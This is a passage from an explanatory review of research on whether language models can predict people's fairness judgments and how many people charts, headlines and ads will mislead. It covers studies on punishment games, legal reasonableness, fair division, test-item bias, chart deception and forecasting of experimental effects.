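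A model can match the average human punishment rate without punishing in the same situations as people. An observer who punished in a random third of the rounds would come as close to the human rate as GPT-5 did. To be useful for prediction, a model must also capture how unfairness and cost affect punishment, which the earlier models failed to do.

The way researchers ask can also change the human rate. In both studies, participants reported how they felt about each split before deciding. Liu and colleagues compared this with a version that did not ask about feelings, and found that people and models both punished more when they reported their feelings first. The increase was larger in three of the four models than in people, so a model that matches people in one version may not match them in the other.

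People's choices in this game are fairly regular. Lei and colleagues fitted a formula with two adjustable numbers that assumes each person has a fixed dislike of unfairness. It reproduced 86% of people's choices, compared with 65% for the assumption that people never pay to punish. The formula had an advantage over the role-playing models because it was fitted to these choices, which the models were not shown. If a researcher can first observe how a person responds to a few splits, such a formula may predict that person's choices better than a language model given a detailed personality profile.

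### What ordinary people find reasonable

The most favourable evidence comes from law, where courts often have to decide what a reasonable person would have done or understood. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments on ordinary people's judgments with seven or eight models. Each run had no memory of the others, so a model could not adjust its answers to look consistent. In half the runs, the model played an invented person with a given age, job, income and political outlook.

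The first experiment was about accidents that a precaution could have prevented. Legal textbooks stress whether the precaution was worth its cost, but people in the original study cared more about whether others usually took it. The second was about a customer who bought something mainly to earn reward points. A shop assistant lied about either the product (calling a camera a bicycle) or the points. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, but also that the customer had consented more fully when told that lie. The table compares the size of these effects for people and for models playing a person.

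| Judgment | What changed | Effect on people | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence (21-point scale) | 90% of others take the precaution, instead of 10% | +5.0 | +9.7 |
| Negligence (21-point scale) | The precaution is cheap enough to be worthwhile | +1.1 | +4.4 |
| How much the lie matters (7-point scale) | The lie is about the points, not the product | +0.9 | +1.4 |
| Consent (7-point scale) | The lie is about the points, not the product | +1.0 | +0.4 |

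All the average effects went in the same direction as in people, even where legal doctrine would suggest otherwise, but their sizes were often wrong. The effect of what others do was about twice as large in the models as in people, and the effect of cost was four times as large, although the human cost effect was small enough to be due to chance. After either lie, the models also saw much less consent than people did. As with exam questions, the models were better at predicting the order of the results than their level.

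Only the third experiment asked about fairness. It described a company that promises no fee, but whose small print allows a $2.99 charge for every payment. Ordinary people rated the charge low on fairness, higher on the customer's consent and highest on the chance that a court would enforce it. All eight models produced the same order, but they rated the charge as significantly less fair than ordinary people did, which resembles the strictness in the pirate experiment. When the models played an ordinary person, their answers moved about 0.3 points closer to people's on a 7-point scale.

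The original experiments were all published by 2021, so the models' training data may have included the scenarios or the results. Arbel's design prevents a model from drawing on its earlier answers, but not on a published article in its training data. New scenarios with unpublished human answers would make a stronger test. Arbel suggests using the method as a check on a judge's intuition or a cheap substitute for a mock jury, but does not propose letting models decide cases.

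*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco) asked 26 models and about 250 people for the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Another 250 people gave the ideal amount instead. The models' typical answers were often close to people's, but some differed greatly.

| Question | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
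| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues conclude that none of the models' typical answers were wildly different from people's. That is hard to accept for immigration detention, where the models' median was nine times as long as people's. They also note that the models' answers tended to favour governments and companies. This bias could mislead a regulator who used the answers to find out what the public would tolerate.

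The models' answers also varied far less than people's. On the landlord question, most models answered 24 hours. The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers were closer together. Predicting what people will call fair requires knowing how much their answers vary as well as the typical answer. Suppose the median tenant thinks 24 hours' notice is reasonable. If nearly all tenants agree, a landlord who gives 24 hours will hear few complaints, but if a third expect 48 hours, there could be many. Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers resembled those of older, white, male and more educated people slightly more than those of other groups.

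### When a model divides the goods

The housing office might skip the prediction and tell a model to allocate the flats fairly. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested this kind of instruction in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro thousands of sets of goods, listed how much each person valued each item, and told the models to divide the goods fairly.

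An invented example shows the choice that the models faced. Ana and Ben inherit three heirlooms.

| | Piano | Clock | Painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ana | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Value to Ben | 50 | 40 | 30 |

Ana values each item more than Ben does, so giving her all three produces the highest total value, 150, but leaves Ben with nothing. If Ben gets the piano and Ana gets the rest, the total is 140. Ben may still envy Ana, because he values the clock and painting at 70 and his piano at 50, but his envy would end if she gave up either one. The second division is therefore envy-free up to one item, and its total value is only 7% lower than the first's.

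A common way to find such divisions is to multiply the values that people get from their own shares and choose the division with the largest product. Here the product is 150 × 0 = 0 for the first division and 90 × 50 = 4,500 for the second. In the simulated cases, Cookson and colleagues found that this method always met the standard and achieved 86% of the highest possible total value. The models achieved 92% to 94%, but did much worse on envy.

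Cookson and colleagues measure the shortfall by dividing the value of each person's share by the value of every other share with one item removed. The lowest of these ratios, capped at 100%, is the score for the whole division. GPT-4o averaged 35%, Claude 36% and Gemini 17%. The models traded most of this kind of fairness for a gain of 6 to 8 percentage points in total value.

Changing the story from siblings dividing heirlooms to teams dividing machines made little difference. Defining the standard and calling it fair helped only slightly. GPT-4o and Gemini did better when Cookson and colleagues presented the standard as a purely mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness, but Claude still favoured total value. All three models also came closer to the standard on real cases from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods, than on comparable simulated cases, which were designed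 to make fairness and total value conflict.

These results seem to contradict the pirate experiment, where models were strict about envy. The difference may be that a model judged its own share in that experiment, whereas here it divided goods among other people. A model might reject Ben's share if it were Ben and still leave him with nothing if it were dividing the estate. The two experiments used different models, so this explanation remains a guess until someone tests the same model in both roles.

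Cookson and colleagues did not ask people to judge the models' divisions. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) does compare models with people. It reports that people often gave more weight to whether everyone ended up about equally satisfied than to whether anyone envied anyone else. Models chose envy-free divisions more often than people did, but they also accepted large inequalities. In the example, the second division leaves Ana with 90 and Ben with 50, which some people would still call unfair. Giving Ana the piano (60) and Ben the clock and painting (70) is more equal, but the total value is only 130, and Ana will envy Ben because she values his two heirlooms at 90. An office that cares about its tenants' reactions should decide which standard it wants before asking a model for an allocation, and then ask a sample of tenants about the result.

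### Test questions that favour one group

Exam boards have a statistical measure of one kind of unfairness, called *differential item functioning* (DIF). A question shows DIF if equally able people from different groups, such as girls and boys, have different chances of answering it correctly. A difference in the groups' overall results is not enough to show DIF, because if girls do better than boys on a whole reading test, they should also do better on most of its questions.

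Test developers sort students by ability and compare the groups within each level. A common measure is

D = −2.35 × ln(odds for the first group / odds for the second group)

Suppose 70% of boys and 60% of girls at the same ability level answer a question correctly. The boys' odds are 70/30, or 2.33, and the girls' are 60/40, or 1.5. The ratio is 1.56, so D is −1.04. A negative D means the question favours the first group, here the boys. Values above 1 or below −1 usually lead to a review if they are too large to be due to chance.

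Measuring DIF takes hundreds or thousands of students from each group, so predicting it from a question's wording alone would be useful. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, tried this with 42,180 English and mathematics questions from US school tests for grades 3 to 11. They trained DeBERTa, a language model smaller than those behind chatbots, on about 80% of the questions and their measured DIF, used another 10% to choose the best version, and tested that version on the rest.

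The table shows how much of the variation in DIF the model explained for each pair of groups. Measured DIF contains sampling error, so even perfect predictions could not explain all the variation. The last column gives a rough maximum, calculated from the spread of the measured values and their average error.

| Groups compared | Variation explained | Rough maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 32% | 73% |
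| Asian and White students | 20% | 59% |
| Hispanic and White students | 16% | 60% |
| Students of lower and higher socioeconomic status | 12% | 52% |
| Black and White students | 11% | 39% |
| Students with and without disabilities | 11% | 49% |
| English learners and other students | 8% | 83% |
| Native American and White students | 4% | Near 0% |

The low figure for Native American students is weak evidence about the method, because an average of only 166 of them answered each question and the measured differences were mostly noise. The result for English learners is more disappointing. Their DIF was the easiest to measure reliably, but the model explained less than a tenth of it. One possible reason is that Maeda and Lu left out the reading and listening passages, which accompanied 37% of the questions and were too long for the model. Unfamiliar words in a passage could make a question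 harder for someone still learning English.

Maeda and Lu also looked for the words that most influenced the predictions. Some suggested bias, such as the names John, Karen and Aaron, which tended to appear in questions that favoured White students. Others, such as "a" and "two", were probably noise. Many reflected skills the tests were meant to measure. For example, "summarize" tended to appear in writing questions that favoured girls. Girls may write better than boys with the same total score, in which case removing those questions would make the test a worse measure of English. They therefore recommend using the predictions to choose questions for review, not to delete them automatically.

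### Whether a test feels fair

DIF does not measure whether students feel fairly treated. If an exam includes a topic that no teacher has covered, girls and boys of equal ability may do equally badly on it, so the question shows no DIF between them, but nearly all of them will call it unfair. Students may also leave an exam satisfied without knowing that others of the same ability had a 10-point advantage on one question.

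Students might also complain about things that no analysis of a question's wording could reveal, such as too little time, a noisy room or an unexplained mark. Even when the wording is the problem, their complaints may not match the statistics. A girl might object to a football question that she answered correctly, and a boy who lost marks because of the word "summarize" might blame himself.

To test whether models can predict these reactions, an exam board could ask students straight after an exam which questions they thought unfair and why. It could then give a model the exam and a description of the students, and ask what share would object to each question. There seem to be no published tests of this kind. Until there are, exam boards will have to ask students to find out whether they feel fairly treated.

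## Can models predict what will mislead people?

In what seems to be the only direct test, most models were poor at predicting how many people a chart would mislead. Other studies have models find flaws in charts and headlines, or rate how misleading they are. A model can do both without being able to predict what readers will believe.

### Three different tasks

A chart of dog adoptions in *CHARTOM* (Bharti, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) shows how these tasks differ. People adopted 250 dogs in 2018 and 300 in 2019. When the vertical axis starts at zero, the second bar is a fifth taller than the first. In the misleading version, the axis starts at 240, so the bars are 10 and 60 units tall and the second is six times as tall as the first, although every number on the chart is correct.

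| Task | Question about the chart | What the answer is checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting a defect | Does the axis start at zero? | The known design of the chart |
| Rating misleadingness | How misleading is the chart? | Labels or ratings from experts or readers |
| Forecasting false beliefs | How many readers will think adoptions rose much more than they did? | What readers believe after seeing the chart |

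A model can spot a chart's shortened axis by applying a rule, whether or not the axis would mislead anyone. Ratings of how misleading the chart is depend more on readers, but they can be higher from readers who weren't misled than from those who were. A reader who notices the axis may rate the chart very misleading, while a reader who overlooks it forms a false belief and sees nothing wrong.

### The misleading effect

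The harm a message does to people's beliefs depends on how many of them would have held the false belief anyway:

misleading effect = share who hold the false belief after seeing the message − share who hold it without seeing the message

An accurate headline can mislead more people than a false one. Suppose a false headline claims that flu jabs contain microchips, and 5% of the people who see it believe it. It misleads at most 500 of every 10,000 readers, because some may have believed the claim already. Another headline, "40 people die in month after flu jab", is accurate but leaves out that about 40 people in a group of that size and age die in any month. If 10% of people who have not seen this headline think the jab is deadly, and 40% of those who have seen it do, the effect is 30 percentage points, or about 3,000 of every 10,000 readers. A fact-checker who looked only for false statements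 would miss the accurate headline, even though it does more harm.

The effect is the share of readers who gain a false belief minus the share who lose it, so a headline that gives 35% of readers a false belief and corrects that belief in another 5% also has an effect of 30 points. The result depends on the comparison group too. Most chart researchers compare a misleading chart with an honest chart of the same data, which measures the effect of the misleading design rather than the effect of seeing a chart.

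### Finding defects in charts

Current models read ordinary charts well but are unreliable at finding what is wrong with misleading ones. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on both tasks. They rewrote a standard 53-question test of chart reading so that the models could not have memorised it. Claude answered 80% of the questions correctly, GPT 91% and Gemini 94%. Claude's true score was probably higher, because it often explained its choice instead of giving only a letter, and the marking program counted correct answers in that form as wrong. Each model did better than the general public on at least 40 of the questions.

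The models then reviewed 2,855 misleading charts, each with one planted defect, and 285 charts from which the researchers had removed the defect. Each model received a list of possible defects with definitions and had to name all that applied. The list came from *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025), for which four specialists had sorted known chart tricks into 21 types.

| Model | False defects per misleading chart | False defects per corrected chart |
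|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8 | 2.2 |

All three models reported about as many false defects on corrected charts as on misleading ones. The most common was that something on the chart was too small, which is partly a matter of taste, so some of these reports may be fair criticism. Claude named the planted defects most accurately, even though it scored lower at reading charts. Nobody has given people the same task, so it is unclear whether human reviewers would do better.

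Researchers can also test whether models spot defects in real charts. *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues) collects 2,604 of them and labels 12 kinds of defect. A perfect score on any such collection would show that a model knows the rules of chart design, but not that it knows which violations mislead readers.

### Judging charts on social media

In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) gave 16 models a less guided task, using 2,336 tweets about COVID-19 that contained charts. Researchers in an earlier study had labelled half of the tweets misleading, because of either design flaws or faulty reasoning, such as showing only the countries that support a claim. The models were told that a chart might or might not be misleading and had to decide for themselves.

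The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between two sets of yes-or-no judgments. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.23, and the 16 models averaged 0.11.

The models' main fault was calling too many charts misleading. Gemma 3 flagged 99.7% of the tweets. GPT-5.4 flagged 86% of the tweets that the researchers had labelled misleading, but also about 67% of the others, so it agreed with the labels only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On a separate collection of 130 charts, all misleading, GPT-5.4 flagged more than 90%. A model that flags nearly everything would also do well on that collection, as Gemma 3 did by flagging 99%.

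The low scores measure disagreement with researchers' labels, which may not match how readers respond. A chart that the researchers thought harmless might still mislead many people, and readers might see through one labelled misleading. Blasilli and Angelini consulted 11 visualization experts, but asked them only which persuasive techniques and motives lay behind the misleading charts. The experts already knew what was wrong with each chart, so their answers don't show how many people would have been misled.

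### Forecasting how many people a chart will mislead

Bharti and colleagues did measure how people read the charts. They made 56 pairs of charts, each pair showing the same data in an honest and a manipulated version, and had 68 students at a US university answer a question about every chart. For the dog chart, the question was how much food the dogs adopted in 2019 would eat if those adopted in 2018 ate a million bags. The answer is 1.2 million, and anything within 10% counted as correct. Someone who judged by the height of the bars on the manipulated chart would say 6 million.

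The table shows the average results for some of the 14 kinds of manipulation.

| Chart and manipulation | Wrong answers, honest version | Wrong answers, manipulated version | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line chart, inconsistent horizontal axis | 5% | 92% | +87 |
| Line chart, upside-down vertical axis | 3% | 83% | +80 |
| Line chart, two vertical axes | 19% | 84% | +65 |
| Pie chart, 3D effect | 25% | 79% | +54 |
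| Bar chart, shortened vertical axis | 31% | 53% | +22 |
| Map, reversed colour scale | 2% | 15% | +13 |
| Bar chart, compressed vertical axis | 76% | 69% | −7 |

A shortened axis, perhaps the best-known chart trick, misled people much less than an upside-down axis. Compressing a bar chart's axis is also a recognised fault, but it did not mislead people at all. A model that only detected faults would treat all seven charts alike.

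Ten models then predicted what fraction of typical university students each chart would mislead. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with the students' actual error rates and were off by 24 percentage points on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the second-highest correlation, at 0.31, and the other eight models had correlations between −0.07 and 0.18.

Across all the charts, about 46% of the students' answers were wrong. Someone who predicted 46% for every chart would miss by about 29 points, judging by the averages for each kind of manipulation. Gemini did better, two Qwen models did about as well, and the other seven models missed by 32 to 46 points. Noise in the students' results explains little of these errors, because with 68 students the standard error for any chart is at most about six points.

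The scoring was somewhat unfair to the models because Bharti and colleagues asked them to predict how many students the chart would mislead, but checked the predictions against all wrong answers, including ordinary mistakes. For the chart with the compressed axis, 76% of answers to the honest version were wrong. A model that predicted that the honest version would mislead nobody would have been marked 76 percentage points off.

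This does not excuse the models' errors on the most harmful manipulations, such as the upside-down axis. Hardly any students answered wrongly on the honest versions of those charts, so the manipulation caused nearly all the wrong answers on the manipulated versions. All ten models predicted too many wrong answers on the honest charts and too few on the manipulated ones, so they underestimated how much the manipulations misled students. Similarly, models tend to predict too narrow a range of difficulty for exam questions.

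Bharti and colleagues did not ask people to make the same predictions, so it is unknown whether a chart designer or a journalist would predict better than Gemini. The ten models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones might do better, but nobody seems to have repeated the test with them.

### Models are misled too

One possible shortcut is to show a model the chart, ask it the question and see whether it gets the answer wrong. Models do misread misleading charts. Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on 143 such charts. The models answered 26.4% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 25.6% for random guessing. On one set of charts designed for testing people, accuracy fell from 80% on honest charts to 39% on misleading ones for humans, and from 52% to 24%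 for models.

Models' mistakes also resemble people's to some extent. Bharti and colleagues ranked the 14 kinds of manipulation once by how badly they misled the students and once by how badly they misled the ten models. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.60. If there are no ties, this means that about 73 of the 91 possible pairs of manipulations were in the same order in both rankings. An upside-down axis, for example, misled nearly all of both the students and the models.

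But there are large exceptions. Tonglet and colleagues report that models correctly answered only 7% of questions about charts that showed amounts as the areas of shapes, while people in an earlier study answered 92% correctly. On charts with two vertical axes, people did worse than the models, answering 16% correctly compared with the models' 36%. The gap on area charts may be partly due to marking, because the models' numerical answers had to be within 5% of the correct value and the human study may have been more lenient.

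Which tricks work on models also varies from one model to another. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, measured this with 800 pairs of charts. The models answered each question on a seven-point scale, such as from "strong decrease" to "strong increase". The researchers calculated how much further from the correct answer a model was on the misleading chart than on the honest one:

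deception score = average of (error on misleading chart − error on honest chart)

If the correct answer is 3 and a model answers 4 on the honest chart and 6 on the misleading one, its errors are 1 and 3, so the pair adds 2 to its total. Like the misleading effect, the score leaves out mistakes that would have happened anyway.

| Model | Upside-down axis | Shortened axis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.18 | −0.01 |
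| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 1.97 | 0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.19 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.09 | 0.66 |

The shortened axis had almost no effect on the two Gemini models, but it raised the students' error rate by 22 points. Someone who used Gemini's answers to predict whether people would be misled would conclude that the chart was safe. Protecting a model from misleading charts would also make it a worse stand-in for human readers, because the protection doesn't change how they see the charts. Tonglet and colleagues had models convert each chart into a table and answer from the table alone, which raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15 to 20 points.

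A model that misreads a chart as showing that dog adoptions rose sixfold has no basis for warning that readers will make the same mistake. Predicting the error requires both the correct answer and an understanding of why a hurried reader would miss it. Similarly, exam research found that the questions models got wrong were only a weak guide to the ones students got wrong.

Models that read charts correctly can also fail to predict how people will misread them. Qwen2.5 was among the better models at answering Bharti and colleagues' questions, but its forecasts of the students' errors had a correlation of −0.07 with the real figures.

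### Accurate but misleading headlines

A headline can mislead by leaving something out. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a news preview with a headline and a picture that suggest a coordinated crackdown on lawbreakers. The full article is about public concern that the operations are too aggressive and affect ordinary immigrants. Someone who reads only the preview would get the wrong idea, although nothing in it is false.

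To study such cases on a large scale, the researchers had models write what a reader would understand from the preview alone and from the full article. If the two interpretations differed substantially, the preview counted as misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 judged each preview, and the researchers kept 6,000 on which both models agreed. Three people checked the 1,000 previews set aside for testing and agreed with more than 94% of the labels.

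Qwen3-VL-235B did best of the other models tested without extra training, labelling 86% of the test previews correctly. It raised few false alarms but missed about a quarter of the misleading previews. A much smaller Qwen model missed 58% of the misleading ones, but this fell to 12% after it was trained on examples that compared the two interpretations.

The human data here are annotators' judgments, not readers' beliefs. The 86% therefore shows that one model largely agrees with two others about what readers would think. The test was also easier than real life because the researchers removed the previews on which Gemini and GPT disagreed. Those may be the previews that readers understand in different ways.

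*RCMN* (Yi, 2026) makes a similar comparison for claims that fact-checkers had investigated. One post gave accurate figures for the change in US poverty under Donald Trump and Joe Biden, but said too little about the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes. It encouraged readers to conclude that Trump's policies had reduced poverty and Biden's had raised it. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, could often work out the conclusion that a post encouraged, but they were much worse at identifying how it misled, such as by omission or exaggeration. The reference answers were again annotations, based on the fact-checks. They describe what readers would probably conclude and don't measure how many readers reached that conclusion.

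In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) wrote several Chinese headlines for each of 60 events and had four models rate how misleading each headline was on a five-point scale. Replacing a neutral verb with a negative one raised the models' ratings by 0.33 to 1.06 points, depending on the model. Twenty people also rated the headlines for the 30 real events, and the same change raised their ratings by 0.76 points.

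The models and people agreed on the direction, but Zhou and Zhang consider their human sample too small to show that the two are equivalent. The ratings also do not show whether anyone was misled. Zhou and Zhang cite a large survey experiment in which clickbait headlines did not measurably increase false recall, distrust or polarization.

The models themselves also rated the same event 0.65 to 0.88 points more severe when the headline was more emotional and gave only an approximate number. Giving them the full article removed 54% to 80% of this bias. A model asked to assess a headline's effect on readers may therefore need the article too, or the headline may sway its assessment.

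The most relevant headline study, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), used models in place of human participants and compared how far their answers and people's beliefs shifted across 63 combinations of headline, political affiliation and label. The correlation with the human shifts was 0.86 for GPT-5.2, 0.85 for a Gemma model and 0.72 for a Llama model. GPT-5.2's shifts were also the closest in size to the human ones, while Gemma's were too small.

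This result is much better than most models achieved on charts, and it suggests that models can sometimes reproduce which headlines change which people's minds. But the models answered as participants and did not forecast how many people would change their minds. The correlation also does not show how well they would predict a misleading effect, because beliefs do not necessarily change for the worse.

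### Deceptive interfaces

Some websites and apps push users into choices they did not intend, for example by adding travel insurance to every booking unless the customer unticks a box. Designers call such tricks dark patterns. A model can identify this one just by detecting the ticked box, but forecasting its effect requires predicting how many customers will overlook the box.

Suppose 40% of customers buy the insurance when the box is already ticked and 10% when it is not. The ticked box raises the purchase rate by 30 percentage points, but some of the extra buyers may have noticed it and been happy to leave it ticked. To find out how many were misled, the company would have to ask customers straight after the purchase whether they had bought insurance. If 25% of customers shown the ticked box had bought insurance without knowing, compared with 1% of those shown the unticked box, the misleading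 effect would be 24 points.

There seem to be no published tests in which a model predicts how many people a deceptive design will mislead. The closest human data come from ordinary usability research, which records people's clicks but rarely studies designs meant to deceive. In the study by Kuric and colleagues, GPT-4.1 missed many of people's mistaken clicks, which is discouraging because deceptive designs rely on the same kind of mistake.

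### Advertising claims

Advertising disputes are often about what consumers take a claim to mean, rather than whether it is literally true. In US court cases, the parties may commission a survey in which one group sees the advertisement and another sees a version without the disputed claim. The misleading effect is the difference between the two groups' answers.

A fruit yoghurt, for instance, might truthfully be labelled "no added sugar" even though the fruit contains a lot of sugar. If 45% of shoppers think the yoghurt is low in sugar when the pot carries this claim, and 20% think so when it doesn't, the claim has misled 25% of shoppers. A model could confirm that the yoghurt has no added sugar and still be unable to predict whether the claim misleads 5% of shoppers or 25%.

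Surveys of this kind would be an excellent test for models, but again, no published study seems to have used them this way. Arbel's experiments on the shop assistant's lie and the $2.99 charge in the small print come closest, but participants only rated written descriptions of the deceptions. Nobody measured how many would have believed the shop assistant or missed the charge.

### How much is known about false beliefs

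Most of the evidence therefore concerns spotting defects or agreeing with other people's labels and ratings. The direct evidence on forecasting false beliefs comes from 112 charts, 68 students at one university and ten models that their makers have since replaced, and the researchers inferred the false beliefs from wrong answers. For headlines, models have reproduced measured changes in belief but did not have to forecast them. For interfaces and advertisements, there is no evidence that models can do either. A publisher can use a model to find a shortened axis or an important omission, but still has to ask readers what they believe after reading.

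## When can a model's prediction stand in for asking people?

A model's predictions can replace a survey when a rough ranking or an average is enough, but only if someone has already surveyed enough people to know how wrong the model tends to be. The evidence is much less encouraging for individuals, small groups and unfamiliar cases.

### The case for substitution

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios that people had already rated in psychology studies, from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. The model's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95, as Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) recount in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. Many researchers took this as a sign that models might replace participants in some studies.

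Two years later, Binz and colleagues released Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. They tested it on participants and whole experiments excluded from the training data, and claimed it could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

Centaur can reproduce both people's typical behaviour and the differences between them. In one task, people make two choices in a row to win a reward. Some plan ahead using what they know about where the first choice leads, while others repeat whatever was rewarded last time. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's simulated players showed much the same mix of strategies as real ones.

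*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing a mechanism for it. This can matter even to someone who only wants a prediction, because without an account of why people choose as they do, the main reason to trust Centaur on a new kind of question is that it did well on old ones.

Other researchers build "digital twins", models that receive a particular person's interviews or past survey answers and respond as that person. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 people. The twins matched people's answers to a large US survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a newer study in which digital twins failed to replicate the views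 of the people they imitated.

### Forecasting experiments

The strongest results come from forecasting experiments, where the model predicts the average difference between groups instead of individual answers. If 50% of people support a policy after reading a neutral text and 54% do after reading a persuasive one, the effect is 4 percentage points.

Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, collected 70 US survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans under each condition, then compared its answers across conditions to predict the effects. An earlier version of the work, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual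 effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. Its correlations stayed high for studies that were not yet public at its training cutoff, so memory cannot explain the result. On 15 very large studies that each compared many treatments, GPT-4's correlations were lower, but so were those of pooled expert forecasts.

GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says its estimates were about twice as large as the real effects, so it would have predicted a rise of about 8 points for the persuasive text. Bickley also says that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

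The newest test, *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026), used much newer models. Vivalt gave them the published plans of economic studies and asked them to forecast each effect directly instead of playing participants. She scored them only on papers whose results came out after the models' training cutoffs. The table shows typical errors (RMSE) on 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Errors are in standard deviations of the outcome, so if exam scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an error of 0.15 is 3 points.

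| Forecaster | Typical error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.146 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.150 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.153 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.153 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.173 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.187 |
| Always predicting no effect | 0.200 |

All the models beat both trivial guesses, unlike most of the models that rated exam questions. GPT-6 Astra's error was 27% smaller than the error from always predicting no effect. Part of the remaining error is sampling noise in the studies. On the papers where Vivalt could subtract this noise, the typical error was 0.12 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.20 for predicting no effect. The models gave a range for each forecast, and these ranges contained the real effect about as often as they should have.

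These forecasts would help a government that must choose a policy before anyone can run a trial. But they concern average effects in planned economic studies, which are mostly small, and show little about whether a model could predict which tenants will be angry about a housing allocation.

### Small changes in wording

Schröder and colleagues suspected that models did well on moral scenarios because the scenarios resembled their training data. They took 30 of the 464 scenarios and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in ways that greatly changed the meaning. Then 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, a mini version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Centaur rated both versions. The table gives some of the average ratings.

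| Original act → reworded act | People | GPT-4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → 0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win → running the course to win | −2.5 → 1.2 | −3.8 → −3.9 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted ones | 2.6 → −1.4 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → 1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

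GPT-4 mini rated running a marathon in order to win as one of the worst acts on the list. On average, the rewording changed people's ratings by 2.2 points and the models' ratings by much less.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4 mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
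| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The near-perfect correlations in the first column show only that a model could tell good acts from bad ones. People's average ratings of the acts in the original scenarios fell into two tight groups, one around 3 and the other around −3. A rule that gave every good act a 3 and every bad act a −3 would also have a correlation of 0.99.

Using people's ratings of the original acts to predict their ratings of the reworded scenarios would give a correlation of 0.54. The two GPT models did no better than that. Llama and Centaur did slightly better, so their predictions reflected some of the changes in meaning, but Centaur's training on millions of human responses gave it no advantage over the Llama model it was based on.

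The test was deliberately hard, and some of the reworded acts are absurd, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, though the instructions warned both people and models to expect this. All four models are also old by now, and newer ones may pick up changes in wording more reliably. That wouldn't necessarily make them better stand-ins, because a stand-in has to match people's ratings even when people misread the question. People gave an average of 1.8 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, probably because many of them read it as helping him across. A model that responded to the actual wording would predict that rating less accurately.

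### Simulated jurors

*Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) tested whether models could stand in for individuals. About 1,200 US adults eligible for jury service read about a robbery trial in which another defendant had confessed, and rated from 0 to 10 how much the confession incriminated the accused. Each person saw one of four versions of the confession, which ranged from naming the accused to mentioning only "the other person".

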